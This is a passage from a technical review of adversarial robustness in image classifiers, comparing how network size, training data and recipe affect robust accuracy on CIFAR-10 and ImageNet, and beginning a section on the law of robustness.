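| 267 million, 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.733 | 70.8 |
| Parameters doubled | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.724 | 71.5 |
| Images doubled | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.561 | 0.717 | 72.0 |
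| Both doubled | 0.054 | 0.093 | 0.561 | 0.708 | 72.7 |

Doubling the parameters alone adds 0.7 points of robust accuracy, and doubling the images alone adds 1.2. Both require the same amount of training compute, because the number of training operations is roughly 7,822 · N · D. For the smallest network, with 6 million parameters, doubling the parameters helps more than doubling the images, because its network term is 0.158.

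The formula also limits how much the WRN-70-16 could gain from more parameters to 4.8 points, the result of setting the network term to zero, as if it had infinitely many. By the same formula, going from 36 to 267 million parameters adds 2.9 points, which is close to the 2.2 to 3.1 points that separate WRN-28-10 from WRN-70-16 in the three pairs. This agreement is reassuring because two of those pairs used a different recipe and much less data.

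Small networks probably lose more than the formula implies. The smallest ones did worse than predicted on large, high-quality training sets, apparently because they could not fit the data. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded runs with both fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million high-quality images when fitting the constants. Since the loss combines clean and attacked performance, the formula can't be used to work out how size affects clean accuracy.

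### Why a network with 79 million parameters beat one with 267 million

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger network must be trained on fewer images. The loss is lowest when a little more compute would reduce it equally whether used for a larger network or for more images. Since the two exponents are almost the same, this happens when the network term and the data term are about equal. For the WRN-70-16 in the table, the data term is much larger than the network term, so the network is too big for its training set.

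This was true of the record holder that Bartoldson and colleagues started from, the WRN-70-16 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Bartoldson's team therefore trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters using the same amount of compute. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.11% clean accuracy, compared with 70.69% and 93.25% for the WRN-70-16.

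The two networks differ in training data as well as size, so comparing them doesn't show that capacity matters little. The same compute can train a network of 267 million parameters on about 100 million images, counting repeats, or one of 79 million parameters on about 340 million. According to the formula, trading size for data in this way puts the smaller network about half a point ahead. Its images were also of slightly better quality.

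Their largest run trained WRN-94-16, a network with 366 million parameters, on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. The training data had one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

Network size and data can also replace each other over a fairly wide range. Halving the network from its best size raises the compute needed by only about 10%, provided the training set grows enough to compensate. Poor images shift the balance toward larger networks, because adding more of them helps little. For the worst image set, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.73, compared with roughly 0.5 for the good sets.

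### The predicted ceiling near 90%

If N and D both grow without limit, only the floor remains. With images of the best available quality, the floor is 0.561, which corresponds to 83.7% robust accuracy. With perfect images (an FID of 0), it is 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8%, the source of the predicted ceiling near 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching it would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs they consider, and roughly 700 million times the compute of their record run. The estimate is this high because the exponents are small. Under the fitted constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a quarter of the loss still above the floor.

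The evidence for a ceiling depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two others. One lets poor image quality limit the benefit of more data, and its loss floor of 0.52 would correspond to a ceiling of about 87%. The other is a plain power law between compute and loss, without a floor. Extended to 10^25 operations, it gives a loss of 0.50 for one of the good image sets, while the formulas with a floor can't go below 0.55 for the same images. The measured runs end many orders of magnitude earlier, so they don't show which formula is right, and the case for a ceiling needs support from something other than the fitted curves.

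### Do humans also fail on the attacked images?

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such a reason in the images themselves, testing whether attacks within the usual limit can change what a picture shows. Three members of the research team labeled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, and later labeled the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labeled the attacked versions too.

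The human participants correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, on average. If they had also correctly labeled all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

The researchers then counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently made the image look recognizably like an object of another class. The rest were too unclear to recognize. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimated human average 96.46%.

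The study gives better evidence that invalid images exist than it does for the 90% figure. The three colleagues who took part are a small sample. Their accuracy on the clean versions was also below 90%, so some of their errors come from pictures that are hard to recognize at 32 by 32 pixels, not from the attack. The match between the human estimate and the fitted ceiling could be a coincidence, since the human estimate depends on which network was attacked. The study cites earlier evidence that images made by attacking robust networks fool humans more easily than others. Attacking a better network could therefore produce more invalid images and a lower human score.

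Invalid images, which no longer match their labels, limit the robust accuracy of networks of any size, because a network can classify them as labeled only by luck. These images may account for up to 7.3 points of WRN-94-16's 20.0-point gap between clean and robust accuracy. Training may have the same problem, because the 10-step training attack also produced at least one image that looked as much like a dog as like the horse it was labeled as. If so, larger networks would fit wrong labels more accurately.

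### Vision transformers on CIFAR-10

For years, every leading network on this benchmark was a wide residual network or a close relative. Juntao Wu and colleagues instead used a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into small patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. Their networks use patches of 2 by 2 pixels. ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters and ViT-L/2 has 302 million. They trained both on the original training set mixed with the 50 million generated images that Wang and colleagues had released. An epoch in the table is 50,000 images.

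| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean–robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 267 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 23.0 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 | 22.4 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.94 | 20.8 |

The second and third rows show the effect of size alone. Multiplying the parameters by 3.6 added 0.40 points of clean accuracy and 0.86 points of robust accuracy. Training the smaller network three times as long, for roughly the same additional compute, added 0.57 points of clean accuracy and 1.21 points of robust accuracy. The record in the last row comes more from long training than from size, since training ViT-L/2 for five times as many epochs added 2.77 points of robust accuracy.

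The smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, beat WRN-70-16 with a third as many parameters, but part of its lead comes from tuning. Juntao Wu and colleagues used a TRADES weight λ of 3, while Wang and colleagues had used 5 for WRN-70-16. At λ = 5, ViT-B/2 reached 93.39% clean and 70.98% robust accuracy, only 0.1 and 0.3 points ahead of WRN-70-16. The transformer also needs a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Its clean accuracy was 75.06% with the optimizer normally used for wide residual networks. WRN-28-10 gained almost nothing from the transformer's optimizer.

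The same experiments show that capacity helps little without enough data. ViT-B/2 trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When nine out of ten training images were generated, the same network reached 94.40% and 73.77%, a gain of about 17 points on each measure. Both runs used half the usual number of epochs.

### The record since 2017

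In April 2026, the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Their WRN-82-8 ranked third. The second-place entry was the same WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, an added operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under standard AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that works around MeanSparse, slightly below that of the original network. The ViT-L/2 was not in the top three, although its reported 74.94% would have put it first.

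The next table follows the main steps from Mądry and colleagues to these networks. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack throughout, so the wide network of Mądry and colleagues scores about 44%, lower than the 45.8% they measured with PGD. The last column lists what changed from the row above, in bold where network size and data changed together. A dash means the table has no published baseline for the same architecture after normal training.

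| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training images | Clean | Robust | Clean-accuracy cost | Clean–robust gap | Changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 46 | 50,000 | 87.3 | 44 | 7.9 | 43 | |
| WRN-34-10, Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 46 | 50,000 | 84.9 | 53.1 | 10.4 | 31.8 | loss |
| WRN-34-20, Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 186 | 50,000 | 85.6 | 56.9 | – | 28.8 | size, recipe |
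| WRN-70-16, same | 267 | 50,000 | 85.3 | 57.2 | – | 28.1 | size |
| WRN-28-10, same | 36 | plus photographs | 89.5 | 62.8 | 6.4 | 26.7 | **size and data** |
| WRN-70-16, same | 267 | plus photographs | 91.1 | 65.9 | – | 25.2 | size |
| WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 267 | 100 million generated | 88.7 | 66.1 | – | 22.6 | data, recipe |
| WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 36 | 20 million generated | 92.4 | 67.3 | 3.4 | 25.1 | **size and data** |
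| WRN-70-16, same | 267 | 50 million generated | 93.3 | 70.7 | – | 22.6 | **size and data** |
| WRN-82-8, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 79 | about 300 million generated | 93.1 | 71.6 | – | 21.5 | **size and data** |
| WRN-94-16, same | 366 | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 | – | 20.0 | size, longer training |
| ViT-L/2, Juntao Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 302 | 50 million generated | 95.8 | 74.9 | – | 20.8 | **size and data**, design |

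Across the four WRN-70-16 results, robust accuracy rose from 57.2% to 70.7% and the clean–robust gap fell from 28.1 to 22.6 points, although the parameter count stayed at 267 million. The training recipes also changed, but most of the gain came with more and better training images. In the three pairs of networks trained on equal data, increasing the parameter count sevenfold to reach this size raised robust accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

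The clean-accuracy cost is the weakest column because the largest networks have no baseline, and the figures it does include can be misleading. The 3.4-point cost for the WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues compares a network trained on 20 million generated images with a baseline that Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained on 50,000 images. A normally trained network given the same extra images might well be more accurate than the baseline, which would make the true cost higher. The ViT-L/2's clean accuracy of 95.76% nearly matches that baseline's 95.83%, but the best normally trained classifiers of any design are now close to 100% on CIFAR-10.

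## Do larger convolutional networks and vision transformers narrow the gap on ImageNet?

ImageNet is a harder test of the capacity explanation than CIFAR-10. Its standard training set, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels, so an attacker can change 49 times as many pixel values as in a CIFAR-10 picture. The networks also have fewer parameters relative to the data. ResNet-50, a common residual network with 25 million parameters, has about 20 per ImageNet training image, compared with about 730 per CIFAR-10 training image for WRN-28-10. If robust classification takes many more parameters than ordinary classification, larger networks should help more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

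### ResNets with up to 638 layers

Kurakin and colleagues tried larger ImageNet networks in 2016, but mostly against one-step attacks. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, used much stronger attacks and much deeper networks. They trained residual networks on images attacked with 30-step PGD at a budget of 16/255, then tested them against 2,000-step PGD at the same budget.

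Both attacks were targeted. For each image, the attack picks one of the 1,000 classes at random and tries to make the network predict it. The target is often an unrelated object, so these attacks are easier to resist than attacks that can aim for any wrong class. The robust accuracies below are therefore comparable with each other but not with AutoAttack scores at 4/255.

| Network | Clean | Robust, targeted PGD | Clean–robust gap |
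|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1 | 42.2 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5 | 43.8 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4 | 44.6 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 20.5 |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2 | 46.7 | 20.5 |

With about four times as many layers, robust accuracy rose by 4.5 points and clean accuracy by 5.1, so the clean–robust gap stayed near 20 points. (The paper's text gives ResNet-638 a clean accuracy of 68.7%, which is 1.5 points higher than its own table.)

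Depth improves clean accuracy much less under normal training than under adversarial training. A normally trained ResNet-152 reached 78.9%. Going to 338 layers added only 0.5 points, and accuracy was flat beyond about 200 layers. The same increase in depth added 3.3 points under adversarial training, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two methods fell from 16.8 points at 152 layers to 14.0 at 338. If normal accuracy stayed level after that, the gap at 638 layers would be about 12 points. Widening also narrowed the gap for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

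Xie and Yuille concluded that even a network with 152 layers is too shallow for adversarial training. Their other experiments suggest that a shortage of layers is only part of the problem. Their networks use batch normalization, which rescales internal signals by the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and these statistics differ a lot between clean and attacked images. They trained one ResNet-152 with separate normalization layers for each kind of image and shared all the other filters. It reached 79.3% clean accuracy with the clean layers and 38.3% robust accuracy with the other set, compared with 78.9% and 39.2% for networks trained for only one of these tasks.

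One set of filters was therefore enough for both tasks. But at test time nobody knows whether an image has been attacked, and clean accuracy was only 64.4% with the normalization layers for attacked images.

Group normalization avoids the problem by computing statistics for each image separately. A ResNet-152 with group normalization, trained on clean and attacked images together, reached 67.5% clean and 39.0% robust accuracy. The batch-normalized version, trained only on attacked images, reached 62.3% and 39.2%. Changing the normalization and the training mix raised clean accuracy about as much as adding 486 layers did. The deeper networks all used batch normalization, so it's unclear whether a deeper network with group normalization and mixed training would get both gains.

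The smaller differences in the depth table also warrant some caution. Halving the batch size from 4,096 to 2,048 raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-152 from 42.2% to 43.3%, an increase equal to most of the gain from adding 48 layers.

### Are vision transformers more robust?

A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture, so each unit in its early layers depends only on a small neighborhood. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for a 224-by-224 picture, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, self-attention scores how relevant each token is to every other token and uses the scores to mix their information, so distant parts of the picture can influence each other from the first layer. After the last layer, a linear classifier picks the label. ViT-S, ViT-M and ViT-B have about 22, 39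 and 87 million parameters, and the 16 in a name such as ViT-B/16 is the patch width in pixels.

Early studies reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu et al., 2022) points out that the results for normally trained transformers hold only for extremely small perturbations. One such study used a budget of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255.

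Much of the apparent advantage of adversarially trained vision transformers over convolutional networks came from the training recipe. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists AutoAttack results at 4/255 from several groups. One group's ViT-S had 39.2% robust accuracy and another group's ResNet-50 had 33.2%, a lead of 6 points. When a third group trained both designs with the same one-step attack for 100 epochs, the transformer led by only about 1 point, 36.6% to 35.5%.

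The transformer had an advantage over the ResNet against attacks that neither network had trained on. In the matched pair, its accuracy under an l2 attack was 41.4%, compared with 18.2% for the ResNet.

Transformers are also harder to train adversarially. Mo and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Without gradient clipping, which caps the size of each weight update, it ended with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. With clipping, it reached 85.5% clean and 48.3% robust accuracy. When they started from random weights instead of those from normal training on ImageNet, its robust accuracy on the *training* images was only about 30%. Mądry and colleagues had fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly with a convolutional network about half the size of ViT-B, so the low training accuracy was probably due more to optimization than capacity.

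They then compared convolutional networks with Swin transformers of roughly similar size. Swin models restrict self-attention to local windows and merge patches between stages. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 | 49.0 | 61.0 |
| Swin-T | 27.5 | 44.0 | 71.8 |
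| WRN-50-2 | 66.9 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| Swin-S | 48.8 | 44.9 | 73.8 |

The choice of architecture family mattered much more than size, and the better family was different on the two data sets. Within a family, two to three times as many parameters added only 1 to 2 points. The table overstates how well transformers do because Mo and colleagues gave the transformers their tuned training recipe and the convolutional networks the default one. On the full ImageNet-1K, their Swin-B was 6 points more accurate on clean images than a WRN-50-2, the best convolutional network on RobustBench at the time (74.4% against 68.5%), but only half a point more accurate under attack (38.6% against 38.1%).

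### Convolutional networks and transformers with the same recipe

Singh and colleagues used ConvNeXt, a ResNet updated with some design choices from transformers, as their convolutional network. They trained it and their vision transformers in the same way, starting from a normally trained network, using strong data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of training images), and attacking each batch with a two-step variant of PGD.

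They also tested replacing the patch stem, the single layer at the start of both designs that cuts the image into separate patches. The replacement, a convolutional stem, uses a few small overlapping convolutions to reduce the resolution gradually. This adds 0.1% to 3.3% to the parameter count, so any improvement has little to do with capacity.

The next table gives their results after 50 epochs, with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 validation images.

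| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean, patch stem | AutoAttack, patch stem | Clean, convolutional stem | AutoAttack, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 | 65.2 | 39.2 | 69.9 | 44.0 |
| ViT-M | 39 | 71.7 | 47.2 | 72.4 | 48.8 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 74.4 | 52.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 69.1 | 47.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 74.1 | 52.3 | 74.1 | 52.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 75.6 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 54.4 |

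The convolutional stem added 1.6 to 4.8 points of robust accuracy to the transformers and at most 1 point to ConvNeXt. At just under 90 million parameters, ConvNeXt led by 4.3 points with the patch stem and by 1.8 with the convolutional one. Training for 250 epochs narrowed the lead further, with ConvNeXt-B reaching 56.1% and ViT-B 54.7%. Under l2 attacks, ViT-B led with 56.3% to ConvNeXt-B's 49.1%. When the training recipes are equal, the better choice between the two families depends on the kind of attack.

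The training recipe improved robust accuracy more than network size did. ConvNeXt-T with the patch stem reached 37.1% robust accuracy when trained from random weights with little augmentation. Starting from normally trained weights raised this to 41.6%, adding heavy augmentation raised it to 46.5%, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised it to 48.6%. Together, these changes added 11.5 points without changing the network's size, while tripling the parameters to get ConvNeXt-B added 7.8. The best version of ConvNeXt-T reached 50.2%, compared with 48.9% for RobArch-L, a network from Peng and colleagues' study of architecture components that has 104 million parameters, 3.6 times as many as ConvNeXt-T.

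### How much does each doubling of parameters add?

Singh and colleagues trained every network in the table with nearly the same recipe, so the results give a reasonable estimate of the effect of size. The next table converts each step up in size into points per doubling of parameters. It uses the networks with a convolutional stem and adds XCiT, a transformer variant that another group trained for 110 epochs against a one-step attack.

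| Step | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy per doubling | Robust accuracy per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S to ViT-M | 23 → 40 | +3.2 | +6.1 |
| ViT-M to ViT-B | 40 → 87 | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S | 29 → 50 | +6.1 | +6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B | 50 → 89 | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| XCiT-S to XCiT-M | 26 → 46 | +2.1 | +4.2 |
| XCiT-M to XCiT-L | 46 → 104 | −0.2 | +2.0 |

On ImageNet, doubling the number of parameters added 4 to 6 points of robust accuracy below about 50 million parameters and 2 to 3 points above that. These figures are approximate because the starting weights and batch sizes differed slightly between networks. On CIFAR-10, a sevenfold increase in parameters added 2 to 3 points, or about 1 point per doubling. The larger gains on ImageNet are consistent with the smaller networks there being short of capacity.

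Small networks may also just learn more slowly. With 250 to 300 epochs instead of 50, the average gain per doubling between ViT-S and ViT-B fell from 4.4 to 3.4 points. For ConvNeXt it hardly changed (4.2 and 4.1), so most of the larger networks' advantage remains after longer training.

Larger networks had less of an advantage in robust accuracy at a larger perturbation budget. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned some of their networks for 25 more epochs at 8/255. ConvNeXt-T reached 68.6% clean and 29.6% robust accuracy, and ConvNeXt-B reached 71.7% and 33.2%. ConvNeXt-B's lead in robust accuracy was 3.6 points, down from 4.9 before fine-tuning, and both networks had a clean–robust gap of about 39 points.

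At 4/255, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less in larger networks. Each adversarial run with a convolutional stem started from a normally trained network of the same architecture, a baseline that most studies lack. After normal training, the small networks scored between 79.2% and 80.9%, and the medium and large ones between 81.6% and 82.6%. Fifty epochs of adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.3 to 11.8 points for ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, and by 6.3 to 8.2 points for ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. Longer training reduced the drop to about 7 points for the small networks and 6 for the large ones.

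InternImage-T, another convolutional design, had 83.5% clean accuracy after normal training and 72.9% after 50 epochs of adversarial training, a drop of 10.6 points.

The clean–robust gap changed less consistently. Between the smallest and largest networks with a convolutional stem, it fell from 25.9 to 21.8 points for the transformers but only from 21.6 to 20.9 for ConvNeXt.

### Training a billion-parameter transformer

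All these networks have at most about 100 million parameters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists two pairs of larger networks that another group trained on ImageNet-1K for 300 epochs. Going from about 89 to 198 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 55.8% to 58.5% for ConvNeXt and from 56.2% to 59.6% for Swin. These gains of 2.3 and 2.9 points per doubling are about the same as the gain from 50 to 100 million parameters.

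Wang and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters. Their method, AdvXL, splits adversarial training into two stages because it would normally take too much compute at that scale.

1. In the long pre-training stage, the network learns from small pictures, by default 112 by 112 pixels, attacked with a single PGD step. With 16-pixel patches, each picture has 49 tokens instead of 196, which cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter.
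2. In the short fine-tuning stage, it learns from full-size pictures attacked with three steps.

A ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-1K at 112 pixels had 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Fine-tuning for 20 epochs raised these to 73.0% and 52.5%, so about three quarters of the final robust accuracy came from pre-training. Pre-training at full size gave 75.5% and 54.5%, which is 2.5 and 2 points higher. Using three attack steps instead of one during pre-training made no difference to the final robust accuracy.

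The largest data sets Wang and colleagues used, LAION-400M with 400 million images and DataComp-1B with about 1.3 billion, pair web images with captions instead of labels. They trained on these pairs with CLIP, a method for training an image encoder and a text encoder so that matching pictures and captions get similar outputs. They kept an already trained text encoder fixed and trained only the image encoder. In each batch, the attacker changed the pictures to make them match their own captions less well than the other captions, and the image encoder was then trained to match the changed pictures to their own captions.

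ViT-g/14, with 1,013 million parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier network, Swin-L, reached 78.9% and 59.6%. Training ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much compute as training Swin-L. ViT-g/14 also resisted attacks it had not trained on, with 70.4% accuracy under an l2 attack and 46.7% under an l1 attack, which limits the sum of absolute pixel changes.

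### Did the size or the data help more?

Almost everything changed at once from Swin-L to ViT-g, including the size, the design, the number of images and the length of training. The final fine-tuning at 336 pixels may also have helped, since Singh and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-B gained 1.2 points of robust accuracy just from testing at 256 pixels instead of 224. Wang and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that vary these factors more separately. Robust accuracy here is under 20-step PGD, and "views" counts the first-stage training images, including repeats.

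| Network | Training data | Views | Clean | Robust | Clean–robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 | 20.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 | 20.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 | 21.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 | 19.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 | 18.9 |
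| ViT-H/14 | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 | 18.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | plus LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 | 18.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | plus DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 | 15.1 |

The models in the first three rows were all trained on ImageNet-1K. ViT-L has about 3.5 times as many parameters as ViT-B and is 1.8 points more accurate on clean images and 2.2 points more accurate under attack. ViT-H gained another 1.7 points on clean images but only 0.2 under attack, even though it took more than three times as much compute as ViT-L and trained against a slightly stronger attack.

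ViT-H did better with more data. On ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images in 19,000 classes, it beat ViT-L by 2.2 points under attack and 1.8 on clean images. This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because pre-training for ViT-H used smaller images and a two-step attack instead of a one-step one. Still, the pattern fits the CIFAR-10 formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, in which a network already large for its training set gains little from more parameters.

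The effect of more varied data at a fixed model size is clearest for ViT-L. Switching from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K with the same number of views added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy. Tripling the views then added another 1.4 and 2.2 points. Longer training on ImageNet-1K had brought diminishing returns, so extra views seem to help mainly when the images are varied enough.

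For ViT-H, moving from ImageNet-1K to DataComp-1B with 20 times as many views raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points and robust accuracy by 13.3, which cut the clean–robust gap from 21.6 to 15.1 points. No change in model size in the table came close to this. Under attacks that ignore a network's gradients, Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger models and more training data both helped, but a tenfold larger model was associated with a bigger drop in attack success than a tenfold larger training set. Wang and colleagues' comparison is easier to interpret because they varied size and data within one model family, although the gain for ViT-H combines the effects of more data and longer training.

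The closest comparison at the largest scale is between ViT-H and ViT-g, both trained on DataComp-1B with the same number of views. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.8% for ViT-H and 71.0% for ViT-g, and clean accuracy was 83.9% for both. Wang and colleagues list 304 million parameters for ViT-H/14, but that is the size of a ViT-L, and the standard ViT-H has about 630 million. If theirs did too, robust accuracy rose by about 1.8 points per doubling of parameters.

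The size of CLIP's *text* encoder made almost no difference to the robust accuracy of ViT-L, which was 62.2% with the base and large versions and 62.3% with the huge version. This is unsurprising, since the text encoder stays fixed and the attacker changes only the image.

The better architecture also depended on the training data. With the AdvXL training recipe on ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points under attack. With LAION-400M, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points, though ViT-L is also about 50% larger.

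Wang and colleagues give no normally trained baseline for ViT-H or ViT-g, so it is unknown how much robust training lowers clean accuracy at this scale. Their robust ViT-g has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 79.2% to 82.6% for Singh and colleagues' normally trained networks with convolutional stems, but those networks were trained on 1.28 million images. A ViT-g trained normally on a billion images would probably be more accurate than the robust one.

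### The current record

The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K appears to be 71.54% under AutoAttack, reported by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They used larger networks and more generated images together, and attribute the result to both. They found that the training loss began to oscillate, which led to overfitting, so they changed the training strategy to limit this.

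The lead over ViT-g is 0.54 points. On the 5,000 test images that Wang and colleagues used, this would be 27 images, less than the standard sampling error of a single accuracy figure. The two results are best treated as a tie, one reached with a billion captioned web images and the other with generated images.

Records set with synthetic training images may also partly reflect those images' similarity to the test set. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that some synthetic images closely resemble test images, and that the test images with the closest matches benefit most. Training on about 1% of the synthetic images, chosen for this similarity, gave robustness comparable to training on the full set. If the same is true on ImageNet, some of the gain from synthetic data would not carry over to new photographs.

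### Comparisons that hold the data fixed

The table below lists the main ImageNet comparisons. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 4/255, except in the rows marked PGD. The ResNet row uses a targeted attack with a budget of 16/255. Because the attacks differ between rows, it is safest to compare the changes within a row.

| Comparison | Same training data? | Clean | Robust | Clean–robust gap |
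|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 to ResNet-638, Xie and Yuille (PGD) | yes | 62.1 → 67.2 | 42.2 → 46.7 | 19.9 → 20.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, Singh and colleagues | yes | 69.1 → 75.3 | 47.5 → 54.4 | 21.6 → 20.9 |
| ViT-S to ViT-B, Singh and colleagues | yes | 69.9 → 74.4 | 44.0 → 52.6 | 25.9 → 21.8 |
| Swin-B to Swin-L, listed by Wang and colleagues | yes | 76.2 → 78.9 | 56.2 → 59.6 | 20.0 → 19.3 |
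| ViT-B to ViT-L on ImageNet-1K, Wang and colleagues (PGD) | yes | 73.0 → 74.8 | 52.5 → 54.7 | 20.5 → 20.1 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet-1K, same (PGD) | yes, but a stronger training attack | 74.8 → 76.5 | 54.7 → 54.9 | 20.1 → 21.6 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet-21K, same (PGD) | yes, but smaller pictures and a stronger training attack | 77.2 → 79.0 | 58.3 → 60.5 | 18.9 → 18.5 |
| ViT-H to ViT-g on DataComp-1B, same | yes | 83.9 → 83.9 | 69.8 → 71.0 | 14.1 → 12.9 |
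| ViT-L, ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K, same (PGD) | no, only the data changed | 74.8 → 75.8 | 54.7 → 56.1 | 20.1 → 19.7 |
| ViT-H, ImageNet-1K to DataComp-1B, same (PGD) | no, size fixed but longer training | 76.5 → 83.3 | 54.9 → 68.2 | 21.6 → 15.1 |
| Swin-L to ViT-g, same | no, size, design and data all changed | 78.9 → 83.9 | 59.6 → 71.0 | 19.3 → 12.9 |

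## What does the law of robustness prove?

The law of robustness is a theorem about every function that a network of a given size can represent, however the network was trained. It gives a lower limit on the function's maximum steepness if the function closely fits noisy training labels. Experiments, by contrast, can show that larger networks gained robust accuracy, but they can't rule out that a small network would have done as well with better training.

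### From a gentle slope to a safe distance

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest value of

|f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

over all pairs of inputs, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score g(x), and g has Lipschitz constant L. Moving the input a distance r changes the score by at most L·r. To change the decision, an attacker must therefore move x by at least

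r ≥ |g(x)| / L

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026), for example, makes this argument. If a training image has a score of 1 and L is 10, no perturbation shorter than 0.1 can change its class.

A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness, but a function with a large one can still be robust, because the large constant may only reflect the scale of the scores. The law fixes the scale by requiring the function to fit labels between −1 and +1.

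The Lipschitz constant is also a maximum over all inputs, so a single steep spot far from any photograph can make it large. According to *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021), a function can fit all its training labels even though its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law's bound on the steepest slope therefore cannot be extended to the average slope.

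### A conjecture about two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They considered networks with a single hidden layer of k neurons:

f(x) = a₁·ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_k·ψ(w_k·x + b_k)

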